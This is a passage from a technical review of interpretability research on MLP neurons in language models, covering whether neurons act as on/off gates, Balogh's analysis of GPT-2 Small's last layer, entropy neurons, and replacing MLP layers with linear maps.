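Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that a neuron can have more than two states worth distinguishing, which a single threshold cannot capture. They recorded activations in four models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, on texts with known categories. Each unit's activations for a given category were roughly normally distributed, and in many of the most active units the distributions for different categories had different means and limited overlap. In one Llama unit, news articles near the middle of the "science and technology" range were about microprocessors, those near the top mixed technology with business, and those near the bottom mixed it with world news and sport.

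If three categories have mean activations of 0, 3 and 6 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold at 1.5 separates the first from the others but merges the second and third. Haider and colleagues instead give each category c a range:

[μ_c − 2.5σ_c, μ_c + 2.5σ_c]

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activation on that category. Their method, NeuronLens, zeroes a unit only when its activation falls within the range for the category they want the model to lose. They compared this with zeroing the same units on every input. The table gives the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, when they targeted one category of news article at a time.

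| Model | Always zeroed: target | Always zeroed: other categories | Zeroed in range: target | Zeroed in range: other categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −27.1 | +1.2 | −26.1 | +1.3 |
| GPT-2 | −87.1 | −15.5 | −84.9 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −93.4 | −66.0 | −93.5 | −48.4 |

In GPT-2 and Llama, using ranges damaged the target category about as much as always setting the units to zero, and damaged the other categories less. It also did less harm to Llama's ordinary text prediction, raising perplexity from 7.0 to 8.0 rather than to 12.8. The smaller damage is partly to be expected, because the method leaves a unit alone on some inputs. Even with ranges, intervening on 30% of the units in a layer of Llama reduced accuracy on the other categories by almost half.

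The larger problem in applying this result to gates is that Haider and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of the hidden state, the vector that passes from one layer to the next, rather than a hidden neuron of an MLP. Such a coordinate is a sum of many contributions and has no activation function of its own, so we have no reason to expect it to have an off state. The result shows that a single threshold can discard information, but not that MLP neurons keep several concepts at different levels. Haider and colleagues also report that ranges worked better than complete zeroing for the features of sparse autoencoders. This comes closer to challenging binary gates, because those features do have an off state.

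MLP neurons in gated models can have more than two states for another reason. Each activation is the product of two numbers, either of which can be negative, so it can be strongly positive, strongly negative or close to zero. Arora and colleagues found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B whose positive and negative activations have different meanings. One is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. If "on" means an activation above zero, this neuron is off for the Russian words, even though it responds strongly to them.

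### Whether neurons are the right unit

Huang and colleagues doubt that individual neurons are the best unit for understanding what a model does, because the descriptions performed poorly and it took many neurons to change an answer. They expect the important structure to be in groups of neurons.

Arora and colleagues reply that earlier work often studied the wrong units. Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders had used the coordinates of an MLP's output. Arora and colleagues found that circuits (small sets of units that reproduce a behaviour) were about 100 times smaller when made of the MLP's hidden activations instead, and that about 200 neurons are enough for subject-verb agreement. They suggest that the difference arises because the activation function acts on each hidden neuron separately, which encourages features to align with neurons. Nothing comparable applies to the output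 coordinates. For the same reason, findings about the hidden-state units in NeuronLens may not generalise to MLP neurons.

The rest of the improvement came from a better way of choosing neurons. To estimate how much each neuron contributed to an answer, Arora and colleagues fixed every gate at its value for the current input and treated the remaining signal as linear. For SiLU, this means replacing z · sigmoid(z) with z times a constant. They used this approximation only to rank the neurons, and tested the resulting circuits in the original model. They found similar results in two Gemma 2 models.

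To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. On this question, 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct made large contributions, and the researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. The researchers then multiplied the activation of one "say a capital" neuron by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions of this type. On most questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

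This differs from what Huang and colleagues found, perhaps largely because the two groups worked in opposite orders. Huang and colleagues chose neurons by their descriptions and then looked for effects, whereas Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effects and then read the descriptions. In Huang and colleagues' tests, neurons chosen by correlation did far better than neurons chosen by description, so the poor results may be partly due to the descriptions rather than to neurons as a unit. Still, Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and their summary of the Dallas example leaves out 234 of its 257 neurons.

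The "say a capital" neuron does not settle whether such neurons are gates either. Scaling it tests intermediate activations, unlike the experiments on the German neuron. But the top answer will flip at some point even if the neuron's influence grows in exact proportion to its activation, because one answer's score must eventually pass the other's.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* supports Arora and colleagues by examining the learned features that were supposed to replace neurons. It counts a transcoder feature as a "neuron feature" if its input and output weights both closely match those of one MLP neuron (a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means the same direction). In the late layers, neuron features account for more than half of all feature activations. They also reappear more consistently than other features when researchers retrain a transcoder.

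## The last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small: seven usually-on neurons and one rarely-on neuron

Most of the evidence so far concerns individual neurons. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh argues that a whole layer, the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, switches between two kinds of computation, and that the on/off states of a few neurons show which tokens need the layer's nonlinear processing. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) then identifies 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons and writes them out as a short program. These two papers make the most explicit case for reading neurons as routing gates. The neurons he picked out track how much the layer contributes, but they are less exclusive than he says, and turning off the central one changes almost nothing.

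### The argument for a switch

Balogh ran GPT-2 Small on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. For each token he recorded the layer's input x and output y, and fitted the best linear map from x to y, as he also does in his study of replacing whole layers with linear maps. What the map misses is

δ = y − (Wx + b)

The length of this vector, ‖δ‖, measures how far the layer departs from linear behaviour on that token.

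He first tried to predict δ from x with polynomials. When this failed, he concluded that the layer makes discrete decisions instead of computing a smooth function, and looked for those decisions in the neurons. He counted a neuron as on when its GELU output exceeded 0.1, and compared the quarter of tokens with the smallest ‖δ‖ (nearly linear) to the 5% with the largest (most nonlinear). Neuron 2123 (N2123) was on for 0.4% of the nearly linear tokens and 80.7% of the most nonlinear ones. Seven other neurons were on for 75% to 99% of the nearly linear tokens, but only 16% to 26% of the most nonlinear ones.

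Balogh calls the seven "consensus neurons" and N2123 the "exception handler". For each token, he counted how many of the seven were on:

| Usually-on neurons that are on | Share of tokens | N2123 on | Average length of layer's output | Rise in perplexity without the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194 | 43.3% |
| 1 of 7 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 156 | 32.6% |
| 2 of 7 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126 | 31.6% |
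| 3 of 7 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102 | 26.7% |
| 4 of 7 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 89 | 19.1% |
| 5 of 7 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82 | 17.6% |
| 6 of 7 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76 | 14.7% |
| 7 of 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70 | 10.1% |

Balogh compares this to software with a fast path and a slow path. When all seven neurons are on, the contributions of the layer's 3,072 neurons mostly cancel and the layer adds little. When few of the seven are on, N2123 turns on and the layer makes a large change. He does not claim that the fast path saves computation, since every neuron computes on every token. He describes the mechanism as "binary routing of continuous signals", in which the on/off states determine whether a token gets nonlinear processing and the sizes of the activations determine how much.

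Balogh also extracted if-then rules, using a different set of eight neurons whose firing rates best separate slightly nonlinear tokens from nearly linear ones. The pattern in which N2821 is on and the other seven are off was 41 times as common among the slightly nonlinear tokens as among the nearly linear ones, and it occurred mostly on function words such as "a", "and" and "is". When N2600 was also on, the pattern occurred on subject pronouns such as "he" and "she". He writes each pattern as a condition followed by an action, such as "apply function word correction".

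A rule can have a ratio of 41 and still cover few of its cases. For example, a pattern found on 0.1% of nearly linear tokens and 4.1% of slightly nonlinear ones has that ratio but misses 96% of the slightly nonlinear tokens. To support the predicate claim, Balogh would also need to show what share of function words produce the pattern and how often other words do. The actions are labels for whatever the layer adds in those cases, and he did not test whether the layer adds something specific to function words.

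### How exclusive the neurons are

According to Balogh, N2123 is 93% to 98% mutually exclusive with each of the seven usually-on neurons, which he calls "a hard IF/ELSE". He measures this as

exclusivity = 1 − (tokens with both neurons on) / (tokens with at least one on)

N2123 and N2 were both on for 18,259 tokens, and at least one was on for 429,427, so their exclusivity is 95.7%. But exclusivity is high for any pair of a rarely-on neuron and a usually-on one. N2123 was on for 11.3% of tokens and N2 for 78.3%. If the two were independent, both would be on for 8.8% of tokens and at least one for 80.8%, so their exclusivity would be 89.0%. Even if N2 were on whenever N2123 was, their exclusivity would be 1 − 11.3/78.3, or 85.6%.

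It is more informative to ask how often each of the seven is on when N2123 is on. Balogh's counts are enough to work this out:

| Neuron | On, all tokens | On, when N2123 is on | Exclusivity if independent | Exclusivity measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 78% | 32% | 89.0% | 95.7% |
| N2361 | 72% | 39% | 89.2% | 94.5% |
| N2460 | 79% | 25% | 89.0% | 96.8% |
| N2928 | 87% | 33% | 88.9% | 96.0% |
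| N1831 | 69% | 15% | 89.2% | 97.8% |
| N1245 | 79% | 22% | 89.0% | 97.2% |
| N2600 | 57% | 40% | 89.6% | 92.8% |

The relationship is real and, for most of the seven neurons, strong. For example, N1831 is on for 69% of all tokens but only 15% of the tokens that turn N2123 on. But if the neurons worked as an IF/ELSE, every number in the third column would be near zero. Balogh also reports a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰, but with half a million tokens, a test of independence can produce a tiny p-value even when the relationship is fairly loose.

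The seven neurons together predict N2123 better than any one of them alone. The best simple rule from the first table is that N2123 is on when at most two of the seven are on. This rule has 76% precision and 67% recall, for an F1 score of 0.71. On 22% of the tokens where N2123 is on, a majority of the seven are also on.

### What the controls rule out

Balogh repeated the analysis with 1,000 random groups, each with seven neurons that are on for more than half of all tokens and one that is on for 1% to 10%. Average exclusivity was higher in 220 of these groups than the original group's 95.8%, and he accepts that exclusivity partly reflects firing rates. The gradient distinguished the original group from the random ones much more clearly. N2123's firing rate falls by 94.3 percentage points as the number of usually-on neurons that are on rises from zero to seven, while the largest fall in any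 random group was 53.5 points. Only ten random groups had a larger ratio between the layer's output lengths at zero and seven.

He also ran the analysis on an untrained GPT-2 Small. There, N2123 was on for about 78% of tokens regardless of how many of the seven were on, and the output length did not vary. The gradient therefore comes from training rather than from GELU's shape. The average exclusivity was still 81.7% in the untrained model, which is further evidence that the score means little by itself.

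Neither control accounts for how Balogh chose his neurons. He searched all 3,072 for those whose firing rates differ most between tokens with small and large ‖δ‖. Seven neurons that are on when ‖δ‖ is small and one that is on when it is large will tend to oppose each other, and the number of the seven that are on will tend to track the size of the layer's output. The random groups were matched only on firing rate, not selected by ‖δ‖. For the untrained model, Balogh reused the same neuron numbers, but its weights are random, so neuron 2123, for example, is an arbitrary choice there.

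A fairer comparison would remove these eight neurons and repeat the search. If the next-best eight produced a similar gradient, many neurons in the layer would be tracking the same property of tokens, and these eight would be convenient examples rather than a special group.

### Why a failed polynomial fit does not establish switching

For the polynomial test, Balogh took the 10% of 100,000 tokens with the largest ‖δ‖, projected the inputs onto their 50 directions of greatest variance, and fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to 70% of the tokens. On the remaining tokens, the polynomials explained at most 6% of the variance of δ in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11. The paper's abstract gives 6% as the maximum for "highly nonlinear layers", although layer 11 is the most nonlinear layer by Balogh's measure. He then grouped layer 9's tokens into clusters in five ways and fitted each cluster separately,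 but the polynomials explained at most 2% of the variance in any cluster.

The test can't distinguish switches from smooth functions, because a perfect switch can be close to a polynomial. For a ReLU neuron whose pre-activation z follows a standard normal distribution, the best linear fit to the output leaves a residual variance of 1/4 − 1/(2π), or 0.091. Adding a z² term reduces this by 1/(4π), or 0.080. A quadratic therefore explains 88% of the variance that the linear fit misses, even though the neuron is a perfect switch.

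Smooth functions can also fail the test. Each GELU neuron is a smooth function of its pre-activation and is easy to approximate. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025) reports that cryptographers who run transformers on encrypted data often replace GELU with a polynomial of degree four or less near zero, where it bends, and treat it as almost linear elsewhere. The layer is harder to approximate because it adds up 3,072 such functions, each of which depends on a different direction in a 768-dimensional space. A polynomial in 50 of those dimensions leaves out the other 718, which hold less than 5% of the input's variance but may still affect a neuron with large weights on them.

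Balogh also had only about 7,000 tokens to fit a cubic in 50 variables, which has 23,426 coefficients for each output when all cross terms are included. Lack of data doesn't fully explain the poor fit, because a cubic in only ten dimensions, with 286 coefficients, did equally badly in layer 9. However, the smaller cubic ignores even more of the input.

*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) avoids the sampling problem by deriving the best polynomial approximation of an MLP from its weights. It also cites work in which purely quadratic functions replace transformer MLPs with no significant loss of performance. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, 2025) presents layers without any activation function, whose outputs are products of two weighted sums, as a drop-in replacement for current ones. Language models therefore don't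 need on/off neurons to work well. This doesn't show what GPT-2's layer does, but it weakens the argument that a computation too complex for Balogh's polynomials must consist of switches.

Only one of Balogh's polynomial tests succeeded. For paragraph breaks in layer 11, a cubic explained 45% of the variance, and replacing the layer's output with the cubic's prediction did not hurt perplexity. Balogh attributes this to a single switching pattern that happens to resemble a polynomial. But if switching can explain both the failed fits and the successful one, the fits are not evidence for switching.

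### Are these neurons ever clearly on or off?

Balogh says that the trained network uses the flat parts of GELU and avoids the transition between them. This is the two-regime claim, and he tested it only indirectly, by repeating the analysis with different thresholds for "on":

| Activation above | N2123 | Seven usually-on neurons, average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13.1% | 79.2% |
| 0.1 | 11.3% | 74.5% |
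| 0.5 | 7.9% | 50.9% |
| 1.0 | 6.2% | 23.4% |

An activation of 1.0 corresponds to a pre-activation of about 1.15, where GELU passes 87% of its input. The usually-on neurons exceed 0.1 on 74.5% of tokens but exceed 1.0 on only 23.4%. On the 51% of tokens in between, which make up about two thirds of the cases that count as "on", the gate is between 57% and 87% open. N2123 is closer to a binary gate because it is below 0.01 on 87% of tokens, though almost half of its "on" cases also fall below 1.0.

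The threshold also affects how much N2123's firing rate falls as more of the seven neurons turn on. With the threshold at 1.0, the rate still falls steadily, but by a total of 23 percentage points instead of 94.

Balogh tested binarisation by giving a classifier either the on/off states or the full activations of the eight neurons he used for the if-then rules. The classifier had to predict whether a token was among the quarter with the largest ‖δ‖. Its accuracy was 79.2% with on/off states and 78.8% with full activations, and Balogh concludes that reducing the neurons to two values loses essentially nothing. But a classifier that always answers "no" is right 75% of the time, so the eight neurons add only about four points in either form. Two predictors that weak can easily have similar accuracy even if binarising discards useful information.

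The full activations contain at least as much information as the on/off states, which can be calculated from them. They scored slightly lower because a logistic regression can only add up its inputs and can't apply a threshold to each one. When the task was to predict the length of the layer's output, full activations explained 36% of the variance and on/off states explained 22%, so the size of the activations matters for that task. The binarisation claim is about running GPT-2 itself on two-valued activations, which neither comparison did.

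### Removing the layer and removing the neuron

The last column of the first table comes from an ablation in which Balogh set the whole layer's output to zero for tokens at each level of agreement and measured the model's next-token perplexity. Perplexity rose by 43.3% where none of the seven neurons were on and by 10.1% where all were, so the number of these neurons that are on predicts how much the layer matters.

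This doesn't show that the eight neurons control anything. The layer's output vector is almost three times as long at one end of the scale as at the other, and removing a longer vector should do more damage. The ablation also removed all 3,072 neurons together, so it can't separate the effect of these eight from that of the rest.

When Balogh set N2123 to zero, perplexity changed by less than 0.1% at every level of agreement among the seven neurons. Forcing it on for tokens where the seven agree had no measurable effect either. He concludes that N2123 is "diagnostic, not causal", and compares it to a display of an election count, which can be removed without changing the result.

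The routing claim therefore fails for N2123. The layer as a whole could still have two modes, with N2123 indicating which one is active, but the averages in the first table don't establish this. An average output length of 102 at three of seven could come from a mixture of tokens near 70 and tokens near 194, as a switch would produce, or from tokens that are all near 102. A histogram of output lengths would distinguish the two cases.

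The last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small also has very little left to route to, because only a final normalisation and the conversion to token scores come after it. The German neuron in Pythia could determine whether later layers completed a phrase, but a neuron in the last layer can't affect any later neuron at its position, and its output never reaches the computation at another position.

### When the layer lowers the probability of the right token

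In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh measured how the layer changes the probability of the correct next token. On average, the layer raised that probability by 0.187 when none of the seven neurons were on and lowered it by 0.020 when all were. The average change became negative once five of the seven were on. Balogh calls the layer counterproductive when all seven are on and suggests that skipping it for those tokens would save computation and improve predictions.

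His own ablation suggests otherwise, because removing the layer at full agreement raised perplexity by 10.1%. The two results are compatible because perplexity depends on the logarithm of the probability, which penalizes confident errors heavily. Suppose the layer changes the probability of one correct token from 0.90 to 0.80 and that of another from 0.001 to 0.01. The average probability falls from 0.45 to 0.41, but the perplexity over the two tokens also falls, from 33 to 11, which is an improvement. The layer helped by the measure the model was trained on, and at full agreement it also moved the right token into first place more often (7,674 times) than out of it (3,530 times).

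### Twenty-seven named neurons

*Darkness Visible* extends the account from eight neurons to 27. Balogh sorted other neurons by how often they were on for tokens that strongly activate N2123. Together with N2123, these neurons form a "Core" of five that are on 90% to 100% of the time, ten "Differentiators" and five "Specialists". The remaining seven are the usually-on neurons. In his program, the Core resets the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "in", the Differentiators suppress wrong candidates, and the Specialists detect paragraph and clause boundaries.

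He then zeroed each group:

| Neurons set to zero | Share of output length when N2123 is strongly active | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Core (5) | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators (10) | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists (5) | 4% | −0.3% |
| All 20 | – | +2.1% |

Removing the entire layer raised perplexity by 16.9% in the earlier tests, so these 20 neurons account for roughly an eighth of its effect. That is a large share for fewer than 1% of the layer's neurons, but a small one for its control system. The neurons that contribute most to the output are also not the ones that matter most for the predictions. Zeroing the Core had a small effect on average, but it raised perplexity by 2.4% on tokens where few of the seven usually-on neurons were on and lowered it by 0.4% where most were. The table does not include those seven, although ablating them would be the most direct test of whether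 their agreement has any effect.

Balogh describes the Core as a "fused mega-neuron" because its members are on for almost the same tokens. The overlap between pairs, calculated as one minus exclusivity, ranges from 0.91 to 0.998. High firing rates inflate the overlap, just as unequal rates inflate exclusivity. Balogh points out that two independent neurons that are each on for 95% of tokens would score 0.90. If each were on for 99.9% of the tokens he counted, they would score 0.998, so the highest overlap could arise without any connection between the two neurons.

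The labels are also unstable. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* labels N2 "general punctuation", while *Darkness Visible* labels it "clausal continuation", on for "and" and "but" in mid-clause and off at clause boundaries, where much punctuation falls. Balogh warns in the earlier paper that he based its labels on the tokens with the highest firing rates and did not validate them. None of the seven neurons has a measured precision and recall for its description, and a list of typical examples is especially uninformative for a neuron that is on for 80% or 90% of tokens.

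### Another account of the same neurons

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had already studied four of the 27 neurons, but neither of Balogh's papers discusses it. N2123 and N2910, from his Core, and N584 and N2378, from his Differentiators, are among six "entropy neurons" it examined in this layer. These neurons have unusually large output weights but hardly favour any token over another.

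Entropy neurons act through the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its standard deviation. An entropy neuron adds a long vector in directions that have almost no direct effect on the token scores. This makes the stream longer, so the normalisation shrinks everything else in it, which brings the token scores closer together. For example, if two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. Halving the scores to 2 and 1 changes the probabilities to 73% and 27%, so the model is less confident but ranks the tokens in the same order.

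To check this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its mean, once letting the normalisation's scale change and once holding it constant. For randomly chosen neurons, the two effects were about equal. In GPT-2 Small, the scale accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect.

This makes it doubtful that the Core resets the vocabulary. Balogh inferred the reset from the tokens that the neurons' output vectors point towards, but Stolfo and colleagues warn that this method misses effects that pass through the normalisation. Their account could also explain why the layer lowers the average probability of the right token while improving perplexity. They found that N2378 slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. An entropy neuron's influence grows with its activation, so it is better described as a graded signal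 than as a gate.

Stolfo and colleagues also found a different trigger for N2123. They fed the model passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, and N2123's average activation changed substantially in the copy. When they disabled an attention head in layer 5 that detects repeated text, N2123's activation dropped. This is hard to square with Balogh's description of N2123 as a sign that the model "doesn't yet know what's happening", because a model reading a passage for the second time can predict the text accurately. Capping N2123 at its usual level during the repetition raised the model's uncertainty only slightly, while capping N2378 reduced it by up to 70%. The small effect of capping N2123 agrees with Balogh's finding that it matters little by itself.

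### "Knowledge neurons" as routing neurons

In 2022 Dai and colleagues reported that some neurons in the language model BERT, which they called "knowledge neurons", seemed to store particular facts. They found these neurons with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each neuron contributes to an answer. Balogh argues that in GPT-2 Small's last layer the method picks out routing neurons rather than neurons that store facts.

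He applied it to 20 factual prompts and took the top 20 neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of these were among his 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of the 27 were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, which is hard to explain if each stores a separate fact. When he zeroed the top 20 neurons, the probability of the right answer rose for 17 of the prompts, and by 8 percentage points on average over all 20, whereas it should have fallen if the neurons had stored the answers.

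In another test, he added up the contributions of the layer's other neurons, starting with the largest, for 160 prompts. The correct answer reached the top ten for only 18 prompts, mostly ones with few plausible continuations, such as "second" after "300,000 km per". "Paris", as the capital of France, ranked 6,092nd. The facts seem to reach this layer from earlier layers through the residual stream, and this layer adjusts them.

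This is good evidence that the neurons the method finds here do not store facts, but weaker evidence that they route. Neurons that lower the model's confidence would also appear for nearly every prompt, and removing them would also raise the probability of a correct answer. One of the eight recurring neurons, N2910, is an entropy neuron. The result is also limited to the last layer. Balogh cites other work in which middle MLP layers do promote correct facts, and he suggests that the last layer has a different role because earlier layers have already assembled the candidates. He also argues that editing MLP weights changes routing decisions rather than stored facts, but he did not edit any weights to test this.

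### Two firing rates for one neuron

The two papers disagree about how often N2123 is on:

| Threshold | *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* | *Darkness Visible* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.3% | 70.9%, by absolute value |
| 1.0 | 6.2% | 11.3% |

Both measurements use GPT-2 Small and about half a million tokens from the same collection. Part of the difference at the 0.1 threshold could come from taking the absolute value, which also counts outputs below −0.1. GELU produces these when the pre-activation is between about −1.5 and −0.25, and N2123 would have to be in that range on 60% of tokens. But GELU never goes below −0.17, so counting negative outputs can't explain the difference at 1.0. One of the measurements must be wrong, or they differ in some way that Balogh does not mention.

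*Darkness Visible* also reports that N2123's activations form two clusters, a large one near 0.3 and a smaller one above 1.5, with a gap around 1.0. Two clusters would be the best evidence in either paper for the two-regime claim. If the large cluster consists of positive outputs, though, N2123 should exceed 0.1 on most tokens, and *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* reports that it does so on only 11.3%.

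The main result also depends on the definition of "on". If N2123 is counted as on by the absolute value of its activation, five of the seven usually-on neurons were on about as often when N2123 was on as they were overall (ratios between 0.96 and 1.01), so the opposition between them and N2123 disappears. None of the seven are on for 2.3% of tokens in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, compared with 0.1% in *Darkness Visible*.

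The two papers also differ on which tokens have none of the seven neurons on. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, these are mainly function words, and the next token is easy to predict, with a perplexity of 5.4. In *Darkness Visible*, many are paragraph breaks and rare word fragments, and the model's most likely next token before this layer has an average probability of only 5.7%. A neuron that signals that none of the seven are on would therefore mean nearly opposite things in the two papers.

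### Other layers and other models

Balogh repeated the search in all 12 layers, which he numbers 0 to 11. He found a rarely-on neuron opposed by one or more usually-on neurons in layers 0, 7, 8, 10 and 11. The number of usually-on neurons grew from one in layer 7 to seven in layer 11. Layer 9 had a rarely-on neuron but no clear group opposed to it. Layers 1 to 3 each had a single "gateway" neuron that took part in most of the patterns typical of slightly nonlinear tokens. Layers 4 to 6 had neither arrangement.

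*Darkness Visible* claims that a readable program exists only in the last layer, based on an automated search for groups of neurons that are on together. The highest overlap the search found in layers 0 to 10 was 0.384, compared with the Core's overlap of 0.998 in layer 11. But when Balogh ran the same search on layer 11, the highest overlap it found was 0.123. Since the search missed the Core, its failure to find a similar group in the other layers isn't evidence that they lack one.

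Balogh tested the neurons with the same eight indices in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, and writes that the pattern does not replicate at larger scales. In layer 11 of Medium, neuron 2123 was on for about 2% of tokens, however many of the other seven were on. In the last layer of Large, neuron 2123's rate rose only from 1.6% with none of the seven on to 8.3% with four on, whereas in Small the rate fell as more of the seven were on.

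These tests can't settle that, because neuron numbers don't correspond across models. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their input and output weights, leaves the layer's function unchanged, so their order depends on the random starting weights. If Medium has a counterpart to N2123, it has a 1 in 4,096 chance of having the same number. Layer 11 is also in the middle of Medium's 24 layers, while *Darkness Visible* predicts that the structure should appear in the last. Balogh acknowledges that the numbers refer to different neurons and leaves a new search to future work.

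A proper comparison would match neurons by the inputs they respond to, as Gurnee and colleagues did. Even between copies of GPT-2 Small that differed only in their random starting weights, just 4.2% of neurons had a close counterpart. The last layers may be the best place to look, because *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that neurons with counterparts in other models keep them through training most consistently in layers 10 and 11. A simple first step would be to rerun Balogh's search on those copies of GPT-2 Small and check whether each has one rarely-on neuron opposed by several usually-on ones. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of either paper.

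Balogh suggests that clean switching may result from limited capacity. A layer with only 3,072 neurons might have to make sharp on/off decisions because it lacks room for smoother ones, in which case the pattern would fade in larger models. He sees the weaker results in Medium and Large as consistent with this, but those results came from arbitrary neurons and would look the same whether or not the larger models have the structure. Dravid and colleagues found that the neurons that recur across models became more selective as models grew, which hints at the opposite trend. Balogh proposes testing narrower versions of GPT-2 and pruned versions of larger models. If capacity is the cause, the pattern should be stronger in the narrower versions and return in the pruned ones.

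## Replacing whole MLP layers with linear maps

A single linear map can't switch between two ways of processing its input, so replacing an MLP layer with one should clearly damage the model if the rest of the model depends on that layer's neurons acting as gates. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh tried this in six GPT-2 and Pythia models, one layer at a time, and perplexity rose by less than 4% for most GPT-2 layers. This is weaker evidence against gates than it seems, because a linear map can fit a layer of perfect gates quite well, and some layers contribute so little that even deleting them raises perplexity only slightly.

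### Fitting the map and choosing when to use it

Balogh recorded a layer's inputs x_i and outputs y_i for 10,000 tokens. He fitted the map by ridge regression, which chooses the matrix W and the vector b that minimise

Σ_i ‖y_i − (W·x_i + b)‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error. The second keeps W from having very large entries to fit input directions that barely vary. In GPT-2 Medium, the linear map has about 1 million weights, compared with 8.4 million in the MLP layer.

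Ridge regression has an exact solution, which can fit an MLP layer much better than a linear map trained by gradient descent. Whipp (2026) found in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* that the exact solution explained 95% of the variance in an early GPT-2 layer's output, while a map trained by gradient descent explained only 25% after 3,000 steps.

Balogh also trained a small classifier to choose between the linear map and the real layer for each token. The simplest version computes a weighted sum of the layer's input, u·x + c, and uses the real layer if the result is positive. Its decision boundary is a hyperplane, and it has 1,025 parameters in GPT-2 Medium. This classifier is a hard gate, but Balogh added it to the model, so its success doesn't show that the model already had such a gate.

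The table gives changes in perplexity when one layer is replaced for every token, and the best single-layer result with a classifier.

| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer | Best result with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | +1.6% | +12.3% | −0.10% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | +0.38% | +3.7% | −0.25% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | – | +117.9% | +1.57% |
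| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | +1.9% | +513% | −0.13% |

The 513% figure is for the first layer of Pythia-2.8B. For the first layer of GPT-2 Large, the figure is only 1.77%. With the classifier, 25% to 56% of tokens in the GPT-2 models took the linear path with less than 1% degradation.

### Why a weak classifier is enough

The classifier predicts poorly which tokens need the real layer. Its AUC was between 0.54 and 0.61, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. AUC here is the probability that the classifier scores a random token that needs the layer higher than a random token that doesn't.

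This is compatible with the small rise in perplexity because the layer's nonlinearity matters little for most tokens. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, Balogh's per-token score for how much it matters had a median of 0.003 and a 95th percentile of 0.45. Suppose the linear map raises the loss by 0.2 on one token in ten and has no effect on the others. Using it everywhere raises the average loss by 0.02 and perplexity by 2%. Using it on a random 40% of tokens raises perplexity by 0.8%. If a classifier with an AUC of 0.6 and normally distributed scores picks the 40%, the map is used on about 28% of the tokens it harms instead of 40%, and perplexity rises by about 0.6%.

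An increase in perplexity of less than 1% is therefore mostly due to the layer, and the fair comparison for the classifier is a random choice at the same rate. In 11 layers of GPT-2 Large, the classifier brought perplexity below that of the original model, which a random choice should not do. But these improvements are at most 0.25%, and Balogh reports the best of several classifier designs for each layer, which favours lucky results.

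### Which tokens need the real layer

Closer testing did not confirm early evidence that the need for the real layer depends on whether a token is a function word, such as "the" or "of", or a content word. The early correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.62 in size, but a regression on 13 features explained less than 1.3% of the variance, and a list of tokens that supposedly always need the real layer failed on new text. The correlation between old and new scores was 0.041 on another part of WikiText and −0.062 on LAMBADA, a collection of fiction. The score of "Side", for instance, fell from 0.42 to 0.08.

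Balogh then looked for regions of the input space where a layer was consistently linear or nonlinear. He sorted the inputs of three layers into 20 clusters each, but scores varied too much within every cluster for any of them to be consistently one or the other.

Balogh concludes that the need for nonlinearity depends entirely on context, which may be too strong. When a few occurrences have very large scores, a word's average can depend on one or two of them, so a list made from a small sample could fail even if words did differ in their need for nonlinearity. The failure on a second part of WikiText fits this explanation as well as his. Under either explanation, the result casts doubt on the if-then rules he derived for the last layer of GPT-2 Small, also from WikiText, because he labelled one of them a correction for function words.

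Layers that are more linear overall on one text also tend to be more linear on others. Whipp measured the share of variance that a linear map explains in each layer of three models, using encyclopedia articles, *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles. Within each model, the layer-by-layer results for each book had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those for the articles.

### Replacing several layers at once

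Replacing the MLP in any one of layers 10 to 13 of GPT-2 Medium with a linear map raised perplexity by less than 3%, but replacing all four raised it by 17.9%. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) attributes such losses to errors adding up in the residual stream and to each replacement changing the inputs of later layers, which makes maps fitted to the original inputs less accurate. When he replaced five whole blocks (attention and MLP together) one after another, the variance explained fell from 94% to 60%, and perplexity rose by 151 points.

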